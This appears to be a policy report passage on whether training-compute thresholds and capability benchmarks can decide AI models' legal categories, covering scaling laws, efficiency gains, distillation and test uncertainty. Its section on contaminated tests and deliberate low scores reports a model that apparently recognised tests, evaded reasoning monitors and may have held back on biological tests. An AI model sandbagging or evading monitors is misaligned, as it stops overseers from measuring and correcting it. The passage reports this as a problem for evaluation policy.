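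## Does training compute still predict what a model can do?

Training compute is still a good guide to which new models will be among the most capable. It is a much worse guide to the smallest model that can do a particular dangerous thing, because developers need less compute each year to achieve the same ability. Estimates of the annual reduction range from about a third to nine-tenths. Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses after release, which can make the same model considerably more capable.

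### Scaling laws

The case for compute thresholds rests on scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's errors to its training compute. Researchers fit them to the results of many training runs. They measure the errors as loss, a number that is higher the worse a model predicts the next token in a text. A common formula is:

loss = irreducible loss + a × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, and a and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The irreducible loss is what would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict the next word of a text every time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimated α at 0.093 for a modern transformer. With that value, ten times the compute removes about 19% of the reducible loss, and another tenfold increase removes 19% of what is left. Steady improvement therefore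 requires compute to keep multiplying.

Lower loss matters to a regulator only if it makes a model better at tasks. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Its statistical analysis separates the effect of compute from those of release date and developer. It implies that a language model answering half the questions correctly would get about 69% right with ten times the training compute, other things being equal.

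Compute explained only 32% of the differences in scores among all 809 models, and 45% among models from ten major developers. Compute mattered far more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute 88% of GPT-4.5's performance to scale. GPT-4.5 was the best model in the last part of their data, but OpenAI has not published its training compute, which makes the 88% figure less certain.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) covers longer tasks, using the "time horizon" measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it can complete half the time. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in size but share a training method, compute explained about 91% of the variation in time horizons on a logarithmic scale. Adjusting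 for how well the developers had balanced model size and data raised this to 95%. The results cover only these two families, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred Qwen's time horizons from other tests.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler base their proposal to use compute as an initial filter on scaling laws. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues take the same position in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. They call a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and want lawmakers to provide a way to update it.

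Much of the case for such a filter is practical. Training a leading model takes a lot of compute, and the cost keeps most universities and small companies below the threshold. Cloud companies' records also make it hard for a developer to understate its compute by much. A developer could instead stay below the threshold by training for less time, but with the same architecture and method, that would normally produce a weaker and less risky model.

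This last point depends on the method staying the same. Mertens and colleagues found large differences in efficiency even after allowing for release date and developer. Among the major developers' models, one at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. Taken literally, this figure means a company could match one of its own 10^25 FLOP models with another that used 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Some of that gap probably reflects specialisation, since a model tuned for academic questions looks efficient on a test full of them.

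A compute threshold may change how developers train models. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that some developers will stop training just below the threshold and release more error-prone models than they otherwise would. Others may switch to designs that need fewer operations. Google DeepMind's Griffin design, for example, performed about as well as transformers after training on less than a sixth as many tokens.

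### Hooker's objections

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that existing thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Some of her evidence has held up better than the rest.

She pointed out that small models often beat much larger ones. For example, Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

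Hooker's examples compare parameters, though, so they are better evidence against a threshold based on parameters than against one based on compute. A small model can use a lot of compute if its developer trains it on enough text. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on the same text as the 405-billion-parameter one, so the design formula gives about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP for the smaller model. A model with 176 billion parameters would reach that total after 710 billion tokens, less than a twentieth as much text.

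Hooker's objection about prediction is stronger. Scaling laws predict loss, but particular skills can improve irregularly or appear suddenly as models grow. Researchers often fit these laws to fewer than 100 models, then use them to forecast results at much larger scales. Some skills, such as writing code, have improved fairly predictably, and the later work on time horizons suggests that broad measures of ability also track compute well. But lawmakers concerned about biological weapons need to know how much compute makes a model useful for building one, and no scaling law predicts that. Hooker found no published justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over a higher or lower figure. Heim and Koessler also acknowledge great uncertainty about the risk at any given level of compute.

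Another of Hooker's complaints is now out of date. In 2024 she thought the thresholds might have no practical effect, because no released model was above the American one and only a handful were above the European one. Within a year, Epoch AI's list had 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands what thresholds are for and misdescribes the laws that use them. Both sides agree that compute should not be the only measure of a model's risk. They disagree about whether it is still worth using as a filter. The answer depends partly on how many dangerous models the filter misses and how quickly that number grows.

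### How quickly the same ability gets cheaper

Researchers usually express progress in algorithmic efficiency as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed ability falls each year. If the factor is three, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take 3.3 × 10^24 in 2024, 1.1 × 10^24 in 2025 and 3.7 × 10^23 in 2026.

A factor of three is the central estimate from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and others. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an updated 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64. At the top of that range, the same ability would take about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in 2026, which a single A100 chip could perform in a day and a half at full speed. That is hard to believe, but the data don't rule it out.

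Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher central figure of six. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed this relationship:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much models gain from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Llama models. Within each family, Meta varied the compute but kept the training recipe the same, which let them separate the effect of extra compute from that of better methods. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

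The result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of four, while Llama 3.1 gives a factor of 20. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference.

Two newer estimates, one from Gundlach and colleagues and one from Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), come from experiments with small models. Both are lower than the estimates from comparisons of released models.

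| Estimate | Annual reduction factor | Reported range | Compute needed in 2026 for what took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | No annual range | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024 | 3 | 1.5–64 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | About 3.5 | 2–40, according to Epoch AI | 2.3 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1–50 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
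| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 2–50 | 1.0 × 10^22 |

The ranges are not directly comparable. Patel and Han's covers one standard deviation, for example, while Epoch AI's is an 80% interval based on its author's judgement. Epoch AI's guess also includes post-training improvements, which the experiments leave out.

The choice of estimate matters under EU law. All six estimates would put the 2026 model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. With a factor of six or ten, it would also be below 10^23 FLOP, the European Commission's indicator for a general-purpose model.

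### Why the estimates disagree

Gundlach and colleagues doubted that new algorithms could explain the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with old and new methods, changing components such as the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters). At small scales, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain, even after including other studies' estimates for the changes they had not tested.

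Much of the rest may depend on scale. The transformer replaced an older type of language model called the LSTM, and its advantage grew with compute. Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient at one level of loss and 29 times at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

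The estimate for 2023 is a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the estimate assumes about 10^22.

If efficiency gains grow with scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. If a mixture-of-experts model were always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, efficiency would not be improving relative to transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate that it would be improving by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, simply because developers were training larger models. A regulator would therefore have to choose a baseline before lowering a threshold by "the rate of algorithmic progress".

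Patel and Han measured the effects of better training methods and better data separately. They trained models on different combinations of public methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and better methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Millidge had made a similar argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), based on the industry's move towards carefully filtered and synthetic text.

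Who benefits from the compute savings depends on their source. Anyone can download a better public dataset, including small developers whose models are far below any threshold. Improvements that work best at large scale mainly help developers with large budgets, whose models are more likely to be covered already. Patel and Han suspect that careful data filtering helps small models more than large ones, so gains from data might shrink with scale while gains from architecture grow.

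None of these experiments was close to a legal threshold. Patel and Han's largest runs used a millionth of 10^25 FLOP. Studies of released models cover larger runs, but they often rely on guesses about how much compute was used. Similar figures can also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that one widely quoted estimate, of about a threefold gain a year, measures the efficiency of running models rather than training them.

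### Distillation

Distillation can cut training compute by more than several years of ordinary progress would, because the student model benefits from its teacher's training. According to Epoch AI, an early example called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Modern models may not compress as well. The counting rules generally leave the teacher's training out of the student's total, so at DistilBERT's ratio, the student of a 10^26 FLOP teacher could use 3 × 10^24 FLOP and stay well below the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

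The same omission affects estimates of efficiency, so Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models. Mertens and colleagues included them and found that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, compared with 2.3 times for DeepSeek. Microsoft's Phi models relied heavily on synthetic data, so part of its apparent advantage may come from compute that went into other models.

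Mertens and colleagues also looked for the smallest model that could reach 15% on MMLU-Pro after adjusting for lucky guesses. Among major developers, the compute required fell 50-fold over about two years. With smaller developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. Because 15% is a low score, the result is weak evidence about dangerous skills, but it does show that a model can meet an older standard of performance with far less compute than frontier models use.

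Lawmakers can cover some of these models by naming the technique used to make them. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report that New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model. The law would therefore apply to a small model trained on a frontier model's outputs, provided someone could prove where its training data came from.

### Reinforcement learning

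Until about 2024, developers made their best models more capable largely by increasing pre-training. They have since made large gains by training models with reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvements came from post-training.

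On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77, o1 scores 2.28 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, with the last two at their high reasoning settings. GPT-4.5, which relied on an unusually large pre-training run, scores only 2.09. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing.

Under their formula, raising a model from GPT-4o's score to o1's through pre-training alone would take about 21 times as much compute with the central value of k, and between 13 and 70 times with the values from individual Llama families. Some of o1's gain comes from the extra computation it uses when it answers, rather than from reinforcement learning.

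The European Commission's general rule appears to count compute used for reinforcement learning, but this only partly solves the problem. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and spends another 10% on reinforcement learning. The total is 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the systemic-risk threshold. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with ten times the pre-training compute. On those tests, this model might perform like one pre-trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

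Post-training accounts for a large share of DeepSeek-R1's compute, which weakens one of Heim and Koessler's reasons for leaving post-training out of the total. Another of their reasons, that scaling laws describe how performance improves with pre-training, is harder to dismiss. An operation used for reinforcement learning may add much more or much less ability than one used for pre-training. The total is well defined, but its relationship to performance is less well established than that of pre-training compute alone.

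Larger pre-training runs may still return. SemiAnalysis says OpenAI has fixed its pre-training problems, which would let it increase both kinds of compute.

### Computation after release

A user can get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, or by asking it to attempt a problem many times and choosing the best answer. Neither adds to the model's training compute. Hooker cites estimates that techniques of this sort can improve performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20 would.

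A language model with 70 billion parameters uses about two operations per parameter for each token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes roughly 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP. A hacker might instead have it make 10,000 attempts to break into a system, each 10,000 tokens long. That would take 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 12 hours on one A100 at full speed. This is only about a millionth of a 10^25 FLOP threshold, but the hacker needs just one attempt to succeed and can easily tell which one did.

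Each equal gain in performance often requires multiplying the amount of reasoning, and some methods of using extra computation eventually stop helping. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that a model at the level of GPT-4 might not make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute, but it also shows a case where performance kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase.

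Ansari points out that neither the EU's systemic-risk threshold nor the former American reporting rule covers inference. He suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons at length.

If inference were added to the training total, a harmless chatbot could cross the threshold just by being popular. The 70-billion-parameter model would use 10^25 FLOP in about two years if it gave 100 million ordinary answers a day, while the hacker's use would add very little to the total. A limit on the computation for each task would come closer to measuring ability, but the classification would depend on how people used the model. The developer could not know that use in advance, and would have no control over it if the model's weights were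 public.

### Why the errors need opposite corrections

Developers have generally used efficiency gains to build better models rather than to spend less on training. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. If that continued, a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would correspond to one of 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026. Over the same three years, with efficiency improving threefold a year, the compute needed to match the 2023 model's abilities would fall to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

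A fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10^26. It also found that the number added each year would keep growing. This could strain regulators and put heavy duties on more developers unless the threshold is raised.

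The fixed threshold also misses more models with the capabilities that worried lawmakers. Running at full speed for a year, 38 A100 GPUs could perform 3.7 × 10^23 operations, while reaching 10^25 would take about 1,000. Lowering the threshold would cover the missed models, but also many harmless ones.

The direction in which the threshold should move depends on what the law is meant to cover. If it is meant to cover models with a fixed ability, such as helping an amateur make a virus more infectious, the threshold should fall to 3.7 × 10^23 in this example. If it is meant to cover the most advanced models of the day, the threshold should rise to 6.4 × 10^26. After only three years, the two corrected thresholds differ by a factor of about 1,700.

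EU law is closer to the second aim because it defines high-impact capabilities in relative terms. A small model with a dangerous but no longer exceptional skill may therefore fall outside the systemic-risk class, even if regulators know about it. California's law focuses on deaths and damage, which fits the first aim better, although its compute threshold is ten times the EU's.

The same ability can also become less dangerous over time. If software companies repair the flaws that a 2023 model could exploit, the same hacking skill does less harm in 2026. Heim and Koessler list such adaptation as a reason to raise a threshold, along with better evidence that the models it covers are safe. More attackers, or better-equipped ones, would be a reason to lower it.

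Hooker proposes instead covering roughly the top 5% to 10% of models each year, ranked by an index of several measures. Ranking by compute alone would raise the threshold as training runs grew but would still miss capable small models, so the index would have to include something like test results to catch them. The number of models covered would also depend on the total, since 5% of 1,000 models is 50 and 5% of 4,000 is 200.

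### What a training total can still show

The first model to reach a new level of ability has usually needed a lot of compute, even if later models reach it with less. Distillation, for example, requires a capable teacher model first. A regulator can therefore use a compute threshold to learn, months in advance, that a company plans to train a model that may do things no earlier model could, even if the regulator doesn't know which new abilities to test for.

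Training compute will not always give advance warning of new capabilities. Epoch AI observes that capabilities have recently improved over a year without much growth in training compute. A company's model could reach a new level of ability through better data or more reinforcement learning, even if its total training compute were ordinary.

Total training compute also cannot show what a model learned. The lower threshold for biological models in the revoked US executive order was meant to account for this. Hooker notes that one such model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded that threshold sixfold without appearing much riskier than its predecessors. She also points out that a developer could avoid the lower threshold, and face the 10^26 threshold instead, by keeping biological data just below half of the training material. The model might still learn a great deal of biology.

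Training compute also excludes the software people build around a model. *When will language models be good enough?* describes reports that recent models running on modest consumer hardware can be nearly as useful for coding as the leading models of late 2025, given the right supporting software. It also mentions an AI worm, a program that spreads between computers, which apparently used a rather mediocre local model inside a sophisticated control program. Improving the control program could make such a worm more dangerous without increasing the model's training compute.

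## Can capability tests decide a model's legal category?

Capability tests can separate models that clearly have an ability from models that clearly lack it. They are much less reliable near a cut-off score, because the result can depend on how many tasks the tester used, which tools the model had, and whether anyone wanted a low score. A law based on tests therefore needs a rule for doubtful results as well as a cut-off.

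EU law already makes capability the main test for its systemic-risk class. Article 51 of the AI Act places a general-purpose model in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with suitable methods "including indicators and benchmarks". But it doesn't name a benchmark (a set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them) or a score. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities.

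### From a test score to a legal criterion

If Parliament wanted stricter duties for models that can carry out serious cyberattacks, officials would first have to define that ability, for example as breaking into a company's network without human help. They would then need tasks that represent it, such as breaking into 100 simulated networks. If every network contained only old, well-known flaws, the test could miss a model that is good at finding new ones.

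The next choice is elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's full ability. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 99.9% on a set of unfamiliar puzzles called ARC-AGI-3 when it used a special harness, the software that connects a model to a test. With the benchmark's standard harness, it scored 62.7%. If a law set its cut-off at 80%, the choice of harness would decide the model's category.

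A law meant to stop criminals should probably let testers use good tools, since criminals would use them too. Testers need to use the same tools on every model if the law is instead meant to identify the most advanced ones.

Officials would also have to choose a scoring method. A model that completes 30 steps of a 32-step attack scores 94% if each step earns credit, but zero if only a finished attack counts. Finally, they would have to set the cut-off, which is partly a political choice.

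### The JRC framework for general-purpose models

The EU's definition of a general-purpose model requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of tasks. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), another JRC study, proposes a way to measure both.

They start from a list of 14 mental abilities, based partly on a psychological theory of human intelligence, and select four:

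- attention and search, such as finding the relevant fact in a long document;
- comprehension and expression;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, such as working out a rule from examples;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

They leave out abilities such as navigation and physical movement, which a model can lack and still be general-purpose. They accept that others could defend a different selection.

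For tasks, they recommend ADeLe, a collection of more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. Following written instructions, a language model rates how much of each ability every question requires, and human reviewers have checked its ratings. A question about a railway timetable might require level 1 comprehension and level 3 reasoning.

To measure a model's reasoning, the tester groups questions into levels by how much reasoning they demand and discards any that demand more of another ability than of reasoning, so that the model doesn't fail a question because it misread a difficult text. The model's reasoning ability is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. If it gets 90% right at level 2, 70% at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 20% at level 5, its reasoning ability is 4.

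This avoids the problem of averaging raw scores from benchmarks that differ in difficulty and in how many points a model can get by guessing. The ratings also help predict results on new questions. Given one question that a model will get right and one that it will get wrong, predictions based on ADeLe usually identify which is which at least 85% of the time.

Burden and colleagues would then tie the levels to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could solve a level 3 question. For the lower levels, dozens of answers per question would be enough, but confirming that a question belongs at level 5 would take about 100,000 people. The researchers suggest extrapolating from easier questions or recruiting specialists instead. This makes the top of the scale, where the leading models are, the least certain part.

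The tester finally combines the four results, either by averaging them or by counting how many exceed a cut-off. The type of average can change the model's classification. If a model scored 5, 5, 5 and 1, its arithmetic mean would be 4.0, its geometric mean 3.3 and its harmonic mean 2.5. With a cut-off of 4.0, it would count as general-purpose only if the tester used the arithmetic mean. A rule requiring three passes out of four would also include it.

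The 15 language models in the study had fairly even abilities, and the type of average made little difference in practice, far less than the cut-off did.

| Cut-off for the average | Models included, out of 15 | Lowest model included | Highest model excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 8 | Llama 3.2 90B (3.63) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (2.85) |
| 4.0 | 4 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (4.13) | GPT-4o (3.90) |
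| 4.5 | 1 | OpenAI o1 (5.33) | OpenAI o1-mini (4.44) |

Burden and colleagues think a cut-off of 4.0 fits regulators' expectations well, but by their own figures it would exclude GPT-4o, which they mention as a model it would include. It would also exclude Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with several times the compute that triggers the EU's presumption of systemic risk, but include a far smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A cut-off nearer 3.5 would better match ordinary ideas of a general-purpose model, at least for this group of models.

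The study leaves the choice of cut-off to the authorities but specifies test conditions: no human help, fixed settings, the same tools for every model, checks for leaked questions, and small changes in wording to see whether the answers stay consistent. It acknowledges that small differences near the cut-off are hard to deal with and that developers might exploit them.

### Using another model as the cut-off

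*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests identifying models in the systemic-risk class by comparing each one with a reference model that the regulator chooses. Its example uses four benchmarks. The formula multiplies a model's score on each benchmark, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, by a weight, then adds the products and subtracts 5.25.

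| Benchmark | Subject | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond | Hard science questions | 3.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 2.60 |
| MATH-level-5 | Mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 |

The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of results on which models differ most. That combination accounted for 69% of the variation among 33 models. GPT-4o, the reference model in the example, scored 0.99. A version of Mistral Large scored 0.94 and would fall outside the class.

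An extra 1.6 percentage points on the science questions would have closed that gap. Even on a test with 400 questions, chance alone would typically move a score by about 2.5 points, so these results give almost no reason to put the two models in different legal categories.

To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues would begin with cheap tests and stop if a model did badly. For example, a model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing. In their own data, this rule would have exempted DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. It scored only 49.9% and came 31st out of 33 because it kept reaching the test's limit on text before giving an answer.

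In the same data, Llama 2 7B, a small and much older model, is listed with a score of 73.3% on hard mathematics, slightly higher than OpenAI's o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the exercise as a proof of concept with many known failures, and they had to estimate a few missing scores. A regulator would need much cleaner data, but the method is simple enough for a developer to apply.

### Saturated tests

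A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score close to the maximum, so it no longer distinguishes between them. This can happen quickly. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, henry reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

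The two scores come from slightly different tests. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, of which two are public, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A score of 97.6% therefore means that a model solved 40 of the 41 private problems. The corrections can't explain a rise of more than 90 points, but they could easily move a model across a nearby cut-off, since each problem is worth 2.4 points. Epoch had already changed several models' scores in January 2026 because of two faulty problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

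Hobbhahn and colleagues would count a benchmark as saturated once the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum. On a test with 41 problems, all three would have to answer every problem correctly. Tier 4 would not be saturated by this definition, although OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes it as saturated. A legal definition would have to account for the number of tasks.

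Saturation matters less when a law depends on whether a model has a fixed ability. For example, a score of 98% is enough to show that a model can break into an ordinary company's network, even if ten other models score the same. But EU law compares models with the most advanced ones, so a saturated test is of little use in applying it.

### Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons

One way around saturation is to combine many benchmarks on a single scale and replace the easy ones over time. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the method of Ho and colleagues to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows this curve:

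expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Some models have been tested on both old and new benchmarks, so the index can place all the models on the same scale. Scores are first adjusted for guessing. On a test with four options per question, 40% becomes 20%, because random guessing would get 25%.

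A benchmark's slope, or how steeply its scores rise with capability, affects how useful it would be near a legal cut-off. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. As a model's capability rises from 145 to 150, its expected score goes from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 49% to 59% on WeirdML. A regulator with a cut-off in that range would learn more from ARC-AGI.

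The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a cut-off of 145 would mean three-quarters of the way from the first model to the second. The index includes 90% intervals, which show when a classification would be doubtful. Epoch AI gives o1 a range of about 141 to 144, clearly below 145, and o3 a range of about 145.3 to 148.5, just above it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's range, about 143 to 147, includes the cut-off.

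A single score also hides differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. A law that classifies models by their hacking ability would need a separate score for hacking.

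METR's time horizons have a more natural unit, the time a person would need for a software task. A legislator can understand an eight-hour cut-off without knowing anything about the tests behind it. The scale also has no fixed maximum, but testers need longer tasks to measure better models, and paying people to do those tasks for comparison gets expensive.

The standard measure uses a 50% success rate, which may be too low for a company that needs reliable software and too high for a hacker who can try again and might accept 5%. Software tasks are also a poor guide to whether a model can help someone make a biological virus more infectious. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists METR's time horizons among the results that go into the index, so the index and the time horizons are not fully independent.

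### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold, unlike a capability threshold, is based on how likely harm is and how bad it would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives an example from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows no more than one failure per billion flight hours if the failure would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. At that rate, a fleet flying 50 million hours a year would have one such failure every 20 years on average.

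Participants in an expert meeting organised by the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD thought similar figures would be hard to set for AI. The most advanced systems are new and keep changing, there are few past incidents to learn from, and the same model can have many uses. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

The missing information is mostly about people. Suppose 100 people a year try to make a dangerous virus, and a model raises each one's chance of success from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. The expected number of successes rises from 0.001 to 0.01 a year. Testers could estimate the tenfold increase by having volunteers do harmless versions of the work. But they couldn't tell from any test of the model whether 100 people or 10 were trying, a difference that would change the risk by another factor of ten.

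Capability thresholds are easier to apply because testers can check them. But Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, warns that high capability does not always mean high risk, and that a model with unremarkable general scores may still help with a cyberattack or a nuclear weapon. He would combine tests of general capability with safety benchmarks for particular harms. These benchmarks are less mature, though, and tests for harmful manipulation are at an early stage.

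AI companies already use capability thresholds in their own safety policies. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. These thresholds determine which safeguards the company applies. Unlike a legal threshold, they are set and applied by the company that makes the model.

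### Contaminated tests and deliberate low scores

Test questions can leak into a model's training data, and the model may then reproduce memorised answers to questions it could not otherwise solve. Burden and colleagues recommend regularly replacing the questions or adjusting the scores statistically. Under a law that imposes duties on capable models, this contamination would make a model look more dangerous than it is.

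Keeping the questions secret helps, but then developers cannot run the test themselves. Secrecy can also be incomplete. OpenAI, for example, funded the FrontierMath benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest publishing most benchmarks and keeping some hidden for the regulator.

The opposite problem is deliberate underperformance, which would become more tempting once a high score brought legal duties. A developer might train a model to do badly on the relevant test or run the test with poor tools. Hobbhahn and colleagues would prohibit training on the test questions and let the regulator substitute its own result if it gets a much higher score with the same method. They also expect companies to avoid low scores to protect their reputations. That is plausible for programming and mathematics, but a low score on a test about biological weapons will deter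 few customers.

A model might also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's assessment found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it was better at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning. thezvi noted a slight fall in its results on some biological tests and raised the possibility that it was holding back. Scores vary for many reasons, so the fall by itself is not evidence of that. But testers cannot always tell whether a model scored low because it was unable to do the task or because it did not try.

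Developers can also reduce a model's ability for good reasons. Suppose a company removed material on cyberattacks from a model's training data, and the model scored 45% on a hacking test instead of 60%. If the legal cut-off were 50%, this change would take the model out of the category.

That would be the right result if the ability were really gone. EU guidelines do not accept teaching a model to refuse as grounds for leaving the systemic-risk class, but removing knowledge is different in principle. If the company published the model's weights, though, anyone with suitable data and chips could try to train the knowledge back in. A tester could check whether this works by retraining the model with a fixed amount of compute and then repeating the test.

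### How many tasks are enough?

Even an honest, well-designed test has some random error, because it uses a limited number of tasks. The usual measure of this is the standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a model's score is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the share of tasks the model completes and n is the number of tasks. If a model completes 55 out of 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100), or about five percentage points. If the cut-off is 50%, the score is about one standard error above it, so a tester can be only about 84% confident that the model's true success rate is above the cut-off. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would score 55 or more about 18% of the time.

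With 400 tasks, the same score has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The cut-off is then two standard errors away, which gives about 98% confidence that the model is above it. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks, so scores close to the cut-off need much larger tests. It would take about 1,700 tasks to establish with 95% confidence that a model scoring 52% is above the cut-off.

These figures assume that the tasks are independent. If a set of 100 tasks consists of 20 problems in five versions each, and a model that solves one version always solves the other four, the set effectively tests only 20 problems, and the standard error would be about 11 points. Running the same tasks repeatedly doesn't solve this, because it only reduces the variation between runs.

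Developers could also exploit repeated testing by submitting only their lowest score. A model with a true success rate of 55% has about a 13% chance of scoring below a 50% cut-off on 100 tasks. If the developer could take five tests, each with different tasks, the chance of at least one score below the cut-off would rise to about half. To prevent this, the law would have to require developers to submit every result.

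Adding tasks reduces sampling error but does not correct a bad test. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the two harnesses were 37 points apart, more than seven times the 5-point standard error of a 50% score on a 100-task test. A full statement of measurement uncertainty would have to include such differences as well as sampling error.

### Guard bands and who bears the doubt

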